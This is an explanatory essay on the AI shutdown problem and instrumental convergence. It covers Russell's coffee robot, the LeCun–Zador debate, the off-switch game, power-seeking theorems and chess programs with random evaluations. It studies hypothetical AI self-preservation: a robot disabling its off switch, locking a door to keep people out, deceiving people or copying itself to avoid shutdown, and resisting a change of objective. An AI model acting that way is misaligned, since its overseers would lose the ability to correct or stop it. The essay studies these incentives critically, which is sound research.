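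The condition that the world model covers shutdown is harder to meet when a planner learns from its own experience. Martin and colleagues show that the longer AIXI survives a dangerous environment, the more confident it becomes that the environment is safe, because only its own death could correct it. Suppose a learning planner starts with even odds between a 2% risk of shutdown at every step and no risk at all. After a hundred steps without a shutdown, it gives the risky hypothesis only about a 12% probability. For the coffee robot, that would raise the discount factor at which pressing becomes worthwhile from 0.922 to about 0.991. A planner that learns only from its own survival may therefore underestimate the danger and fail to protect itself. The effect disappears if the planner can also learn about shutdown by other means, such as watching other robots or reading about them.

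### Why a chess engine guards its king but not its power supply

In chess, all four conditions hold for the king. The world model includes the checkmate rule, and legal moves can prevent checkmate. The search often detects checkmate in time, and losing is worth less than playing on. A minimax program that scores only wins, draws and losses will therefore defend its king whenever its search finds that neglecting the king loses, even without a term for king safety.

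The first two conditions fail for the computer's power supply, since chess positions and moves don't involve it. A power cut would stop the program from winning as surely as checkmate would, but the search never simulates a power cut.

Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* uses chess engines as evidence against instrumental convergence. No engine resists being switched off just before it delivers mate, even though "you can't checkmate if you're unplugged," as the essay puts it, adapting Russell's line. The essay's explanation is that a chess engine's goal applies only to one game or even one move, whereas evolved creatures have goals that persist across situations.

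A variant of chess can help to separate these explanations. Suppose the program has a battery that loses one unit every move, and the rules let it use a turn to recharge. If the battery runs out, the program loses the game. The objective is still to win this one game, and the program still forgets everything afterwards. But a search that looks far enough ahead would now use some turns to recharge, because otherwise it would lose every long game. It would do this because its model now includes the battery and an action that affects it.

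Thornley makes a similar argument about DeepMind's MuZero. He writes that we can be fairly confident MuZero doesn't know people could shut it down and can't stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. MuZero learned its world model only from moves and their results in games. Thornley contrasts it with a robot that knows about its off switch and can interfere with it, or can block people's access to its power source. That robot's behaviour depends on which outcome it prefers.

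The essay also recommends telling an AI system to pursue its goal "only while you are running". This wouldn't remove the incentive by itself. AIXI already collects rewards only while it is running, and when rewards are positive, it avoids death because it collects more the longer it runs. The essay's other proposal, to set the reward to zero after any resistance to shutdown, would work on the coffee robot, because pressing would then be worth 0 and going straight 0.904.

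### Zador's objection that pressing is rarely optimal

Zador questioned whether disabling the human would be the best plan. In the 2019 debate he argued that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of attacking anyone. He guessed that killing everyone would be the best plan only in situations with a probability close to zero.

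Russell answered that the objection was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Pressing the button was optimal in the problem he had specified. Zador offered a different analogy. If the task is to find two numbers that add up to 4, then 642 and −638 are a correct answer, but not a natural one.

To apply Zador's point to the coffee example, suppose that pressing the button has some chance of provoking a response that stops the robot for good. With no discounting and a 2% shutdown risk per step, the robot still presses the button if that chance is below about 7.8%. If the shutdown risk is 0.1% per step, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. So when shutdown is unlikely, even a small danger in resisting makes compliance the better plan. This doesn't refute Russell's claim that such a problem exists, but it limits how many realistic problems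 resemble it.

The force field supports Zador's argument less because, as Russell pointed out, we also want to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. The search can choose any action that lowers the risk of shutdown without sacrificing too much of its objective, and switching off the human is only one such action. A harmless-looking alternative would make violence less likely, but the robot would still be preserving itself.

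### LeCun's objections

LeCun first replied that the drive is temporary. Once the robot has brought the coffee, "its self-preservation instinct disappears" and you can turn it off. This is correct for a one-off errand, and the drive disappears even before the robot delivers the coffee. When the coffee is one step away, going straight and pressing first both succeed with probability 0.98, so the robot no longer has a reason to press. Behaviour that search recomputes from the final objective should fade in this way, whereas a stored survival goal might persist. An experimenter could test for this difference.

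But the human is most likely to want the robot off while it is doing something wrong, before the coffee arrives. Many jobs also have no last delivery. Suppose the robot with a discount factor of 0.9, which went straight for a single cup, instead gets a new order five steps away after every delivery, without end. Never pressing is worth about 1.14 cups and pressing at the start about 1.27, so the same robot now presses, because one step of delay protects every later cup.

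LeCun also called instrumental subgoals "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and cited orangutans, which are intelligent but not social and don't seek dominance. In a planner, an instrumental reason is as strong as the difference it makes to the final objective, which is 0.076 of a cup in the basic coffee example. That is weak enough for a modest penalty to outweigh it. But if nothing opposes it, a planner that always picks the highest-scoring plan will act on a difference of 0.001 as reliably as on a large one.

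His main argument was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. In the coffee example, a penalty of 0.08 for pressing the button is enough to keep the robot on the direct route. The required penalty grows with the length of the trip. If the coffee is fifty steps away, going straight succeeds with probability only 0.364, and the penalty has to exceed 0.616. But pressing can never gain the robot more than the value of the coffee, which is 1, so a penalty of 1 always works here.

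In the toy problem, choosing a large enough penalty is easy, but specifying what it applies to is harder. If the robot can also lock the kitchen door to keep the human out, and the penalty covers only the button, the search will choose a plan that locks the door. Thornley raises this problem for aversions that developers train into an agent. A powerful agent could mislead people, make threats, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that don't respond to the button, and training against each trick separately may not produce a general aversion. He also worries that an aversion strong enough during training could fail to restrain the agent when it later finds an unusually large opportunity.

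LeCun expected designers to correct such gaps by adding new terms to the objective as problems came up. But if the world model predicts that the human will change the objective from coffee to tea, and the planner scores that future by its present objective, it has the same reason to prevent the change as to prevent a shutdown, because either can stop the coffee from arriving. LeCun also proposed that people could physically attack a dangerous machine or build a second machine to defeat it. These proposals are mostly about who would win a conflict, although a planner that could predict such responses would give lower scores to plans that provoke them, as with Zador's retaliation.

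Russell replied to the argument from design that capable people choose bad objectives all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun thought it showed that people notice bad side effects and fix them. Both readings are reasonable, but Facebook's system wasn't a planner with a model of the engineers who were about to change its objective.

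Thorstad (2026) develops a more basic objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent won't necessarily preserve itself just because doing so helps with one of its goals, since it may have others, such as respecting human preferences. The conclusion that it will preserve itself depends on assumptions about what all its goals are and how much each one counts. The coffee robot satisfies these assumptions trivially because it values only coffee, but for a planner with several terms in its objective, they have to be checked case by case, as with the penalty above.

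LeCun added in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous yet. Developers trained systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the systems then carried out their task without using it. Machines found new strategies for reaching an objective only in games and simple simulations. The two kinds of system differ much as a lookup table differs from a search, and this was a fair reason to doubt that Russell's argument applied to the products of the time.

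Since then LeCun has set out to build the kind of machine that was missing. Brown University (2026) introduced him as executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs when he lectured there in April 2026. In his slides for that lecture, *World Models*, LeCun (2026) describes search-based planners with "guardrail objectives", which score the predicted states along the way and act as safety constraints. These are the safeguard terms he called for in 2019. Whether such a planner would resist shutdown depends on whether its world model covers shutdown and whether its guardrails cover the ways of preventing it.

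### Russell's alternative

Russell drew a different conclusion from the coffee robot, that we should stop giving machines fixed objectives. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows how this would change the value of shutdown. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

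Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 6 on average, if the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones. The robot leaves the off switch working because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

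The human in the coffee example gives the robot no such information, because the chance of shutdown is 2% at each step whether or not fetching the coffee is a good idea. To the planner, the human is no different from a random power failure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the robot models the human this way, waiting never beats the better of the other two options.

Waiting is also less valuable if the human is unreliable. With the numbers above, it beats acting immediately only if the human judges correctly more than 60% of the time. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. And if the robot is certain that its action is worth +10, any chance of a mistaken shutdown makes waiting worse than acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where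 the human first communicates a preference. When the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

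## How many objectives favour keeping options open

The coffee robot protects itself to achieve one particular objective, and only for some parameter values. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied how common such behaviour is by keeping the environment fixed and varying the objective. They took Markov decision processes without rewards and asked which actions would be optimal for most possible reward functions.

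### One end state against three

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or go into a hallway that leads to three rooms. Once it enters a room, it stays there. The objective gives every state, including being off, a reward that the robot collects at each step it spends in that state. The reward for being off can therefore be high, whereas the coffee robot's objective fixed it at zero.

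If each state's reward is drawn independently at random from the same continuous distribution, each of the four states where the planner can end up is equally likely to have the highest reward. If the planner maximises its average reward over an endless future, only the state where it ends up matters. Switching off is therefore optimal one time in four, and going into the hallway is optimal three times in four.

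Discounting weakens this effect because the reward for the hallway itself starts to count. Let *X* be the reward for being off, *Y* the reward for the hallway and *M* the highest reward among the rooms. With a discount factor γ, the hallway is the better choice when

$$(1-\gamma)\,Y + \gamma M > X$$

If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, entering the hallway is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/4, where γ is the discount factor. This probability is 72.5% when γ is 0.9 and 62.5% when γ is 0.5. When γ is 0, the planner compares only the reward for being in the hallway with the reward for being off, so the two actions are equally likely to be optimal.

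### Power as an average over objectives

The hallway gives the robot more control over its future than being off does. Turner and colleagues turn this into a number they call power, which measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many objectives. For a state *s*, a discount factor γ and a distribution *D* of reward functions *R*,

$$\mathrm{Power}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr]$$

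Here *V\** is the optimal value of the state under *R*, and 𝔼 is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front converts a total, which would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into an average reward per step.

If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Power also depends on how freely the robot can use its options. A room with two cells has a power of 2/3 if the robot can stay in either cell. If it can stay in only one and must leave the other immediately, the room's power approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the robot can collect the second cell's reward only every other step.

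The hallway's power happens to equal the probability that entering it is optimal, but power is an amount of reward and the probability is a share of objectives. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. The claim that optimal planners tend to seek power in this sense is therefore not true by definition and has to be proved for particular kinds of environment.

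### The symmetry argument

Power also depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. If they all reward only being off, being off has the most power. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues consider all the ways of rearranging the rewards. If being off has the highest of any four different rewards, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, swapping that reward with the reward for any of the rooms produces an objective that favours staying on.

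| Objective | Off | Room A | Room B | Room C | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| Swap off with A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Room A |
| Swap off with B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Room B |
| Swap off with C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Room C |

Four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them, and the swaps turn those 6 into 18 different arrangements that favour the hallway. These counts are the same for any four different numbers.

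The general theorem applies when the set of futures available after one action contains a copy, with states relabelled, of the set available after another. Each reward function that favours the smaller set can then be paired with one that favours the larger set, by rearranging which states get which rewards. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the arrangements, in which the larger set gets at least as many votes as the smaller one.

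If whole futures match in this way, the result holds for every discount factor, but few environments are that regular. For a planner that maximises average reward, only the states where it can end up need to match, which is a much easier condition to satisfy. Most models represent shutdown as a single state with no exit. If the agent could instead settle in any of several other states, most objectives favour avoiding shutdown. By the same reasoning, a robot will tend not to settle on any one spot on the floor, though it may well cross that spot on its way elsewhere. But a robot can't leave shutdown once it enters, so if it tends not to end up there, it also tends never to enter.

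Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man with the usual score removed. Running into a ghost leads to one final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, though most are nothing like the game's own score.

### Why this needs no stored subgoal

The theorem is about which actions are optimal, regardless of how a system computes them, so it applies to an exhaustive search, a lookup table and a program with a stored goal of keeping its options open. The robot outside the hallway only has to compare the rewards it could reach and head for the highest. It never computes its own power, which is an average over objectives, most of which it doesn't have. A planner without explicit subgoals will therefore keep its options open under most objectives in such an environment.

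Real planners often miss the optimal action, and this can reverse the preference. In another example from Turner and colleagues, going left leads to a state where half the actions reach one end state and half reach another. Going right leads to a state with three possible end states, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. With independent random rewards, an optimal planner that maximises average reward goes right for three objectives in five. A planner that explores by trying random actions will almost certainly miss the two rare end states. It then finds two end states on the left and one on the right, so it goes left for two objectives in three. Monte Carlo tree search has the same limitation because its choices depend on the options its simulations have found.

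### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and selects an outcome. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the parameter can switch its choice from the first set to the second. If every parameter that leads to the first set has *n* rearrangements that lead to the second, with no overlap between them, then at least *n* times as many parameters lead to the second set. In the hallway example, *n* is 3.

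Some very bad decision-makers meet this condition. A robot that always heads for the end state with the lowest reward also stays on in 18 of the 24 arrangements, because being off has the lowest reward in only 6. A robot that picks an end state at random stays on with probability 3/4, whatever its objective. Chess programs that score positions at random show a related preference for mobility. A robot that always switches itself off isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

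The majority in favour of staying on therefore comes from the number of outcomes on each side and doesn't require intelligence. But competence affects whether the procedure chooses between immediate actions or later outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli use the start of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible actions. If every action except climbing down the ladder were fatal, a procedure that looks only at the reward attached to each action would choose a fatal one in four out of five arrangements of those rewards. A planner that searches far enough to compare later outcomes would usually climb down, because a living player can reach many more of them.

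Turner and Tadepalli make a similar comparison for leaving the game's first room. Far more screens are reachable outside the room than inside it, so an exhaustive search 1,000 steps deep that picks the final screen with the highest reward would leave under nearly every reward function. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning program, doesn't explore well enough to get out, so changing its reward function can't retarget it to the other rooms. They speculate that stronger learning and planning methods will generally be more retargetable, because people value them for their ability to pursue many different outcomes.

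### Agents that learn their goals

A trained system doesn't always end up with the objective its designers chose. The video game CoinRun is a standard example. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's experience fitted two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns a random goal from the set of all goals under which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. Training doesn't limit the rewards for states the agent never visited, so we can rearrange those rewards freely. Suppose the agent is now in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and every state it could reach is also new. If it can keep returning to *n* of those states, at least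 *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour carrying on, which is again three in four for three rooms.

This version of the argument needs a sufficiently high discount factor because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. A swap works if the agent's discounted number of visits to the other state exceeds 1. If that state is a room where the agent can stay, γ must be above 0.5 when the room is two steps away and above about 0.82 when it is ten steps away. The proof also assumes that no reward is negative, which matters for the same reasons as it did for the coffee robot.

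The agent in this model does store a goal, but that goal needn't mention survival. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training produces a goal, and they list this among the assumptions that future work should examine. Turner also had doubts about it. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli cite Turner's 2022 argument that capable reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce networks best understood as optimising their reward. Rewards adjust the network during training, but this doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. This doubt matters less for a search-based planner with a written objective, because the search maximises that objective directly.

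### How strong the bias is

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gives an agent randomly selected desires, and finds that rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires unchanged. Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that the agent makes a choice with probability above 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of choices available. With four choices, a probability of 26% would count. An agent that dies hasn't changed its desires, so the bias towards unchanged desires isn't a bias towards survival.

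The size of a bias also depends on how we group the choices. The robot outside the hallway has four complete plans, and each is best for a quarter of objectives, so no plan has an advantage. The majority of three in four appears when we group the three plans that begin by entering the hallway. This grouping helps predict whether the robot will switch off, but not what it will do afterwards.

A majority of objectives can also favour staying on by only a small margin. If staying on reduces the robot's reward by 0.1 at every later step, perhaps because the robot has to keep people away from its switch, the share of objectives that favour staying on drops from 75% to about 65%, assuming uniform rewards and no discounting. A reduction of 0.25 lowers the share to about 50%.

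### Which objectives people choose

The share of possible objectives that favour keeping options open predicts behaviour only if real objectives resemble a random sample of the possible ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. For example, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it hardly makes Thorstad more likely to commit one.

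In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad similarly objects to the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it never encountered one in training. The objection is good for systems that learn general concepts from varied experience. It is less reassuring about shutdown if training included few shutdown requests, and Thorstad agrees that adding more would improve safety.

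In another argument, Thorstad replaces the off state with a place called Dreamland. The agent can move freely between Dreamland's many states, all harmless activities such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the hallway still leads to three rooms, a planner that maximises average reward should prefer Dreamland for nine out of twelve objectives. Thorstad concludes that either the danger has an easy technical fix, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states was always a poor guide.

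The second conclusion is more plausible. Most objectives that people write give similar rewards to similar states, and if an objective gave all three rooms the same reward, they would count as one. Staying on would then be optimal only half the time. A defender could reply that the outside world contains differences that matter to people's objectives, while Dreamland contains no such differences. This is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of people's objectives, which the counting argument was meant not to need.

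Knowing what designers usually reward can also strengthen the case for expecting shutdown avoidance. The count includes objectives that give the highest reward for being off, but designers rarely reward a robot for that. All the other objectives favour the hallway.

### When the options cannot be ranked

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility over final outcomes, without rewards along the way. An option gives more power if it offers a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated preferences is more likely than not to choose it. If that option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival often fits this pattern, since a living agent can usually produce the same result as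 a dead one by doing nothing.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power can predict such choices without further information about the agent's preferences. His proof uses a pair of options, illustrated here with four outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that finds one outcome worthless and the rest perfect prefers the first option, while an agent that finds one outcome perfect and the rest worthless prefers the second.

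| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Finds one outcome worthless | 1 | 5/6 |
| Finds one outcome perfect | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent prefers protection from the worst outcome and the second prefers a better chance of the best one, so they choose differently. We can't say which option an agent will probably take if we know only that its preferences are random.

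The convergence result is more predictive when an agent has a realistic chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that such power would attract most expected-utility maximisers, unless they would have to give up a great deal to seek it or already expect to do very well without it. He thinks the result may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world where many compete and none can hope for such power.

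### From staying on to disempowering people

Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They only conjecture that optimal agents with little discounting would also accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) made a stronger prediction, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

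Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support this step. He says an agent may have other goals to weigh, and that it might pursue some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity permanently. He also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Competing goals don't undermine the theorems, because a reward function is supposed to include everything the agent values. But Thorstad is right that the theorems leave a large gap. The robot that enters the hallway harms nobody. To predict a takeover, we would have to add that people stand in the robot's way, that it could overcome them, and that its objective would reward the result enough to justify the effort and risk.

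One agent's power, in this technical sense, doesn't have to reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the order. He expects this to change when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, because one agent can then be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it.

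## Chess search with random evaluations and the preference for mobility

Work in computer chess is closely related to the counting arguments about random objectives. In *Random Evaluations in Chess*, Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the evaluation function of a minimax chess program with a random number generator. The program still followed the rules, but it gave a random score to any position where its search stopped before the end of the game. Such a position was no more likely to get a high score if the program still had its queen.

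At depth one, this program plays at random, because each legal move gets one random number and any move is equally likely to get the highest. But Beal and Smith found that its strength rose rapidly as it searched deeper. More accurate scores can't explain the improvement, because the scores contain no information about the position at any depth.

Deeper search has the ordinary advantage of finding checkmates sooner, and Beal and Smith controlled for this. Heuser's *Randomized Evaluation Functions in Single Agent Search* (2003) says their random mover also searched ahead, played perfectly once it found a win, and otherwise picked a random legal move. The program with random scores still played better. When two random-score programs with different search depths played each other, the shallower one could detect finished games as far ahead as the deeper one, according to Levene and Fenner's *The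 Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*.

Beal and Smith attributed this to mobility. Minimax search with random scores tends to favour positions where the program has many moves and its opponent has few, and such positions are usually good in chess.

### Why the number of choices affects the score

Suppose the program can either give check, which leaves the opponent two legal replies, or play a quiet move, which leaves five. A depth-two search gives each of the seven resulting positions an independent random score between 0 and 1. It assumes the opponent will choose the lowest score, so it picks the move with the higher minimum. The lowest of all seven scores is equally likely to belong to any of the positions, so it comes after the quiet move with probability 5/7. The program therefore gives check about 71% of the time, although it never counts replies. On average, the lowest of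 two such scores is 1/3 and the lowest of five is 1/6.

At depth three, the program also considers its own next move, and there it takes the highest score. Suppose the opponent has only one legal reply to either of two moves. After one of them the program would then have five moves, and after the other it would have two. The highest of the seven final scores is among the five with probability 5/7, so the program now favours the line that leaves it more choice. The two effects reinforce each other:

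| After move A | After move B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 replies | 5 replies | 71% |
| 1 reply, then 5 moves of its own | 1 reply, then 2 moves of its own | 71% |
| 2 replies, then 5 moves of its own | 2 replies, then 2 moves of its own | 79% |
| 2 replies, then 5 moves of its own | 5 replies, then 2 moves of its own | 95% |

This can make the program look as if it values its pieces. A queen in the middle of an open board has 27 moves, so a line that loses the queen usually leaves the program far fewer scores to choose from.

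A programmer could get similar behaviour by scoring mobility explicitly, using the number of legal moves as the evaluation function. But in *An Answer* (Kaindl and Beal, 1994), a published exchange of letters, Beal argued that the two methods differ significantly. Counting moves measures mobility only where the search stops, while random scores make the result depend on the number of moves at every level of the tree. Beal guessed that random scores might do better than counting moves when the search is very deep.

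### The domination theorem

Levene and Fenner (1995), in *A partial analysis of minimaxing game trees with random leaf values*, showed that if moves are better the more they restrict the opponent, random scores produce stronger chess at depth two than at depth one. Their later paper on mobility extends the analysis to any depth. One move dominates another if, at every later level of the search, it leaves the opponent no more choices than the other move does and leaves the player no fewer. The domination theorem states that minimax with random scores is at least as likely to choose the dominating move as the other, and more likely if the number of choices differs at any level.

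Levene and Fenner first show that a move is more likely to be chosen if the opponent has fewer choices, or the player has more, at a single level of the game tree. They then combine as many of these changes as the proof requires.

The theorem assumes that the tree is level-regular, meaning that after a given first move, all positions at the same level have the same number of legal moves. Go comes close to this, but in chess one reply may leave the player thirty moves while another gives check and leaves three. Levene and Fenner defend the assumption as a reasonable approximation that treats every position at a level as having that level's average number of moves. They also give finished games random scores, so their theorem covers a program that doesn't distinguish checkmate from any other position.

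Domination is sufficient for the preference but not necessary, and in many pairs neither move dominates the other. In one of the paper's examples, move *a* leaves the opponent two replies and then gives the player three moves. If move *b* leaves three replies and then two moves, *a* dominates, and with continuous random scores the program chooses *a* about 75% of the time. If *b* leaves only one reply and then two moves, neither dominates, because *b* restricts the opponent more but also gives the player less choice. The program then chooses *a* 45% of the time.

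The theorem predicts which move the program will tend to choose, but whether that move is good depends on the game. Levene and Fenner therefore add a mobility assumption, that a move is better the more it restricts the opponent's choices and the less it restricts the player's own later choices. For chess, they cite D. Hartmann's analysis of grandmaster games, which found a strong correlation between mobility and winning.

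### When deeper search does not help

A move that looks attractive at one depth can look unattractive at the next. Suppose the check described above allows the opponent two replies, each leaving the program one legal move, while the quiet move allows five replies, each leaving the program four. The program gives check 71% of the time at depth two, but only about 19% of the time at depth three. If the check is the better move, the program plays worse when it searches deeper.

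Levene and Fenner give conditions under which searching deeper must help. Every move has to be either good or bad. At the extra levels, good moves must leave the player far more choice, and the opponent far less, than bad moves do. The random scores also need a wide enough range to make ties rare, and the search has to become at least two levels deeper. Their paper leaves open whether one extra level is enough.

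If every position has the same number of moves, the effect disappears, since all moves are then equally likely at any depth. Early theoretical models of minimax also used uniform trees, but their evaluations were mostly right. They led to the odd prediction that deeper search makes a program's judgements less reliable. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, attributes this mistaken prediction to another simplification, the assumption that the values of neighbouring positions are unrelated. In real games these values tend to be similar, and once the model includes this, deeper search improves the judgements. Levene and Fenner suspect that the uniform trees were also partly responsible for the prediction.

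Heuser tested random scores in SlideThree, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle in which every position has four, five or six moves. On average, 50.3% of the moves that the search rated best brought the puzzle closer to its solution, compared with 50.0% for random play. This result is expected under the mechanism, because the puzzle has no opponent to restrict and the number of moves hardly varies.

Beal expected the effect in "essentially all games that humans like to play", but qualified this for Go, where players can move to almost any empty point. The number of moves therefore falls steadily during the game and is nearly the same for both sides. Beal suggested adding the number of captured stones to the random score, but hadn't tried it. This would also give the program an explicit score for material.

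### A dispute about Crafty

In 2010, chess programmers argued online about a report that the program Crafty, set to its lowest skill level, played at almost 1800 Elo, roughly the strength of a good club player. At that level, random numbers make up 99% of the evaluation. Crafty's author, Robert Hyatt, attributed the result to the effect that Beal and Smith had found. Shawul, in *Questions for the Stockfish team*, doubted this and ran matches of 300 games against TSCP, a simple chess program. Crafty scored 59.5 points with purely random evaluations and 122 at its lowest skill level.

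The lowest skill level changes the search as well as the scores. It switches off the techniques that make Crafty search some lines much less deeply than others, and Hyatt argued that the effect is stronger in a broad, evenly searched tree. The remaining 1% of real evaluation may matter too. If a queen is worth 900 points, it still contributes 9 points alongside a random part that ranges from 0 to 99, and across thousands of positions this could easily steer the program away from losing its queen. Shawul changed the evaluation and the search together, so the matches don't separate these explanations. They also lacked Beal and Smith's control, and some of the 59.5 points may have come simply from seeing checkmates.

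Hyatt also reported that Crafty left its pieces open to capture "right and left" when it searched only two moves deep. This follows from the arithmetic above, because at depth two the scores depend on how many replies the opponent has. The program's own loss of mobility after a capture does not affect the scores until depth three.

### Averaging instead of maximising

The preference for mobility comes from taking the highest or lowest score. If a search instead gives each move the average of all the scores below it, the expected result is 1/2, whether there are two scores or five hundred. In the first example, a program that averages would give check exactly half the time.

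Averages of more scores are more stable, and this has a small effect when there are several candidate moves. If one move leads to two random scores and two others lead to five each, the move with two scores has the highest average somewhat more than a third of the time, because its average varies more. But this effect favours moves whose averages are uncertain, and it is the same on the opponent's turns and the program's.

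Monte Carlo tree search also averages scores, but it runs more simulations of moves that have done well, so their scores count more. Suppose each position keeps the random score it first received. The table gives the expected average for a position where the program has two moves and for one where it has five.

| Share of simulations | Two moves | Five moves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every move | 0.50 | 0.50 |
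| 90% to the highest-scoring move | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| All to the highest-scoring move | 0.67 | 0.83 |

So the preference for having more moves appears only as the search concentrates on the best move. On the opponent's turns, the simulations concentrate on moves with low scores, which brings back the preference for restricting the opponent. If the program instead draws a new random number each time it visits a position, no move stays ahead for long, all the averages approach 1/2, and the preference fades as the search continues.

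Strong minimax programs have also tended to move away from searching all parts of the tree equally and towards spending most of their effort on the most promising parts, according to Plaat. Alpha-beta pruning doesn't affect the preference for mobility, because it never changes the result of the search. But if a program stops searching some lines because it guesses they are unpromising, the random scores reflect both how many moves the players have and how many positions the program has examined.

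### Is the preference instrumental?

Beal and Smith's program has no explicit subgoal of mobility. It does not represent the number of available moves, and its scores are unrelated to that number. Yet it plays as if it were gathering mobility as a resource. Whether this counts as instrumental behaviour depends on what end it is supposed to serve.

One can treat the random numbers as an objective. The search picks the best move according to the numbers drawn for that decision, and that move tends to leave the program more choice. Another set of random numbers would usually favour mobility too, for much the same reason that most of Turner and colleagues' reward functions favour the larger set of outcomes. On this reading, the experiment shows that mobility is useful for almost any objective, including ones that nobody would choose.

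The opposing view is that the program has no goal that mobility could serve. It discards the random numbers after each move and never receives the score its search aimed for. The highest of five random numbers tends to be above the highest of two, so the preference for mobility is a statistical by-product that would appear whether or not mobility helped the program. In a game that a player wins by running out of legal moves, the program would still favour moves that left it more legal moves, until a win came within its search. It would probably lose to an opponent that moved at random.

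The program's preference for mobility is a by-product with respect to winning at chess because, like the early queen moves in Cummins's examples, it doesn't depend on whether it helps. The program recognises checkmate, so it has a real objective near the end of the game, but the random scores are unrelated to that objective. The program plays better because mobility happens to be valuable in chess.

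But a small change to the game makes the same preference instrumental. Suppose play stops after three moves, each final position has a fixed random score, and this score is the program's payoff. The search would again favour the line with five final moves over the line with two, but now this would raise its average payoff from 2/3 to 5/6. If every final position had the same score, the preference would disappear. The search can therefore be identical in both games, and the difference is whether the scores it maximises are the program's actual payoffs.

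Most evaluation functions are informative but imperfect. In *Randomised Evaluations in Single Agent Search*, Althoefer and Heuser (2005) studied what happens when a program adds a little randomness to an informative evaluation. If two moves are tied, but the first can lead to three positions with the best score and the second to only one, small random changes make the program choose the first move 75% of the time. The program therefore prefers having more good options, rather than more options of any kind. In SlideThree, adding randomness often helped the program solve more puzzles, and the benefit grew with search depth.

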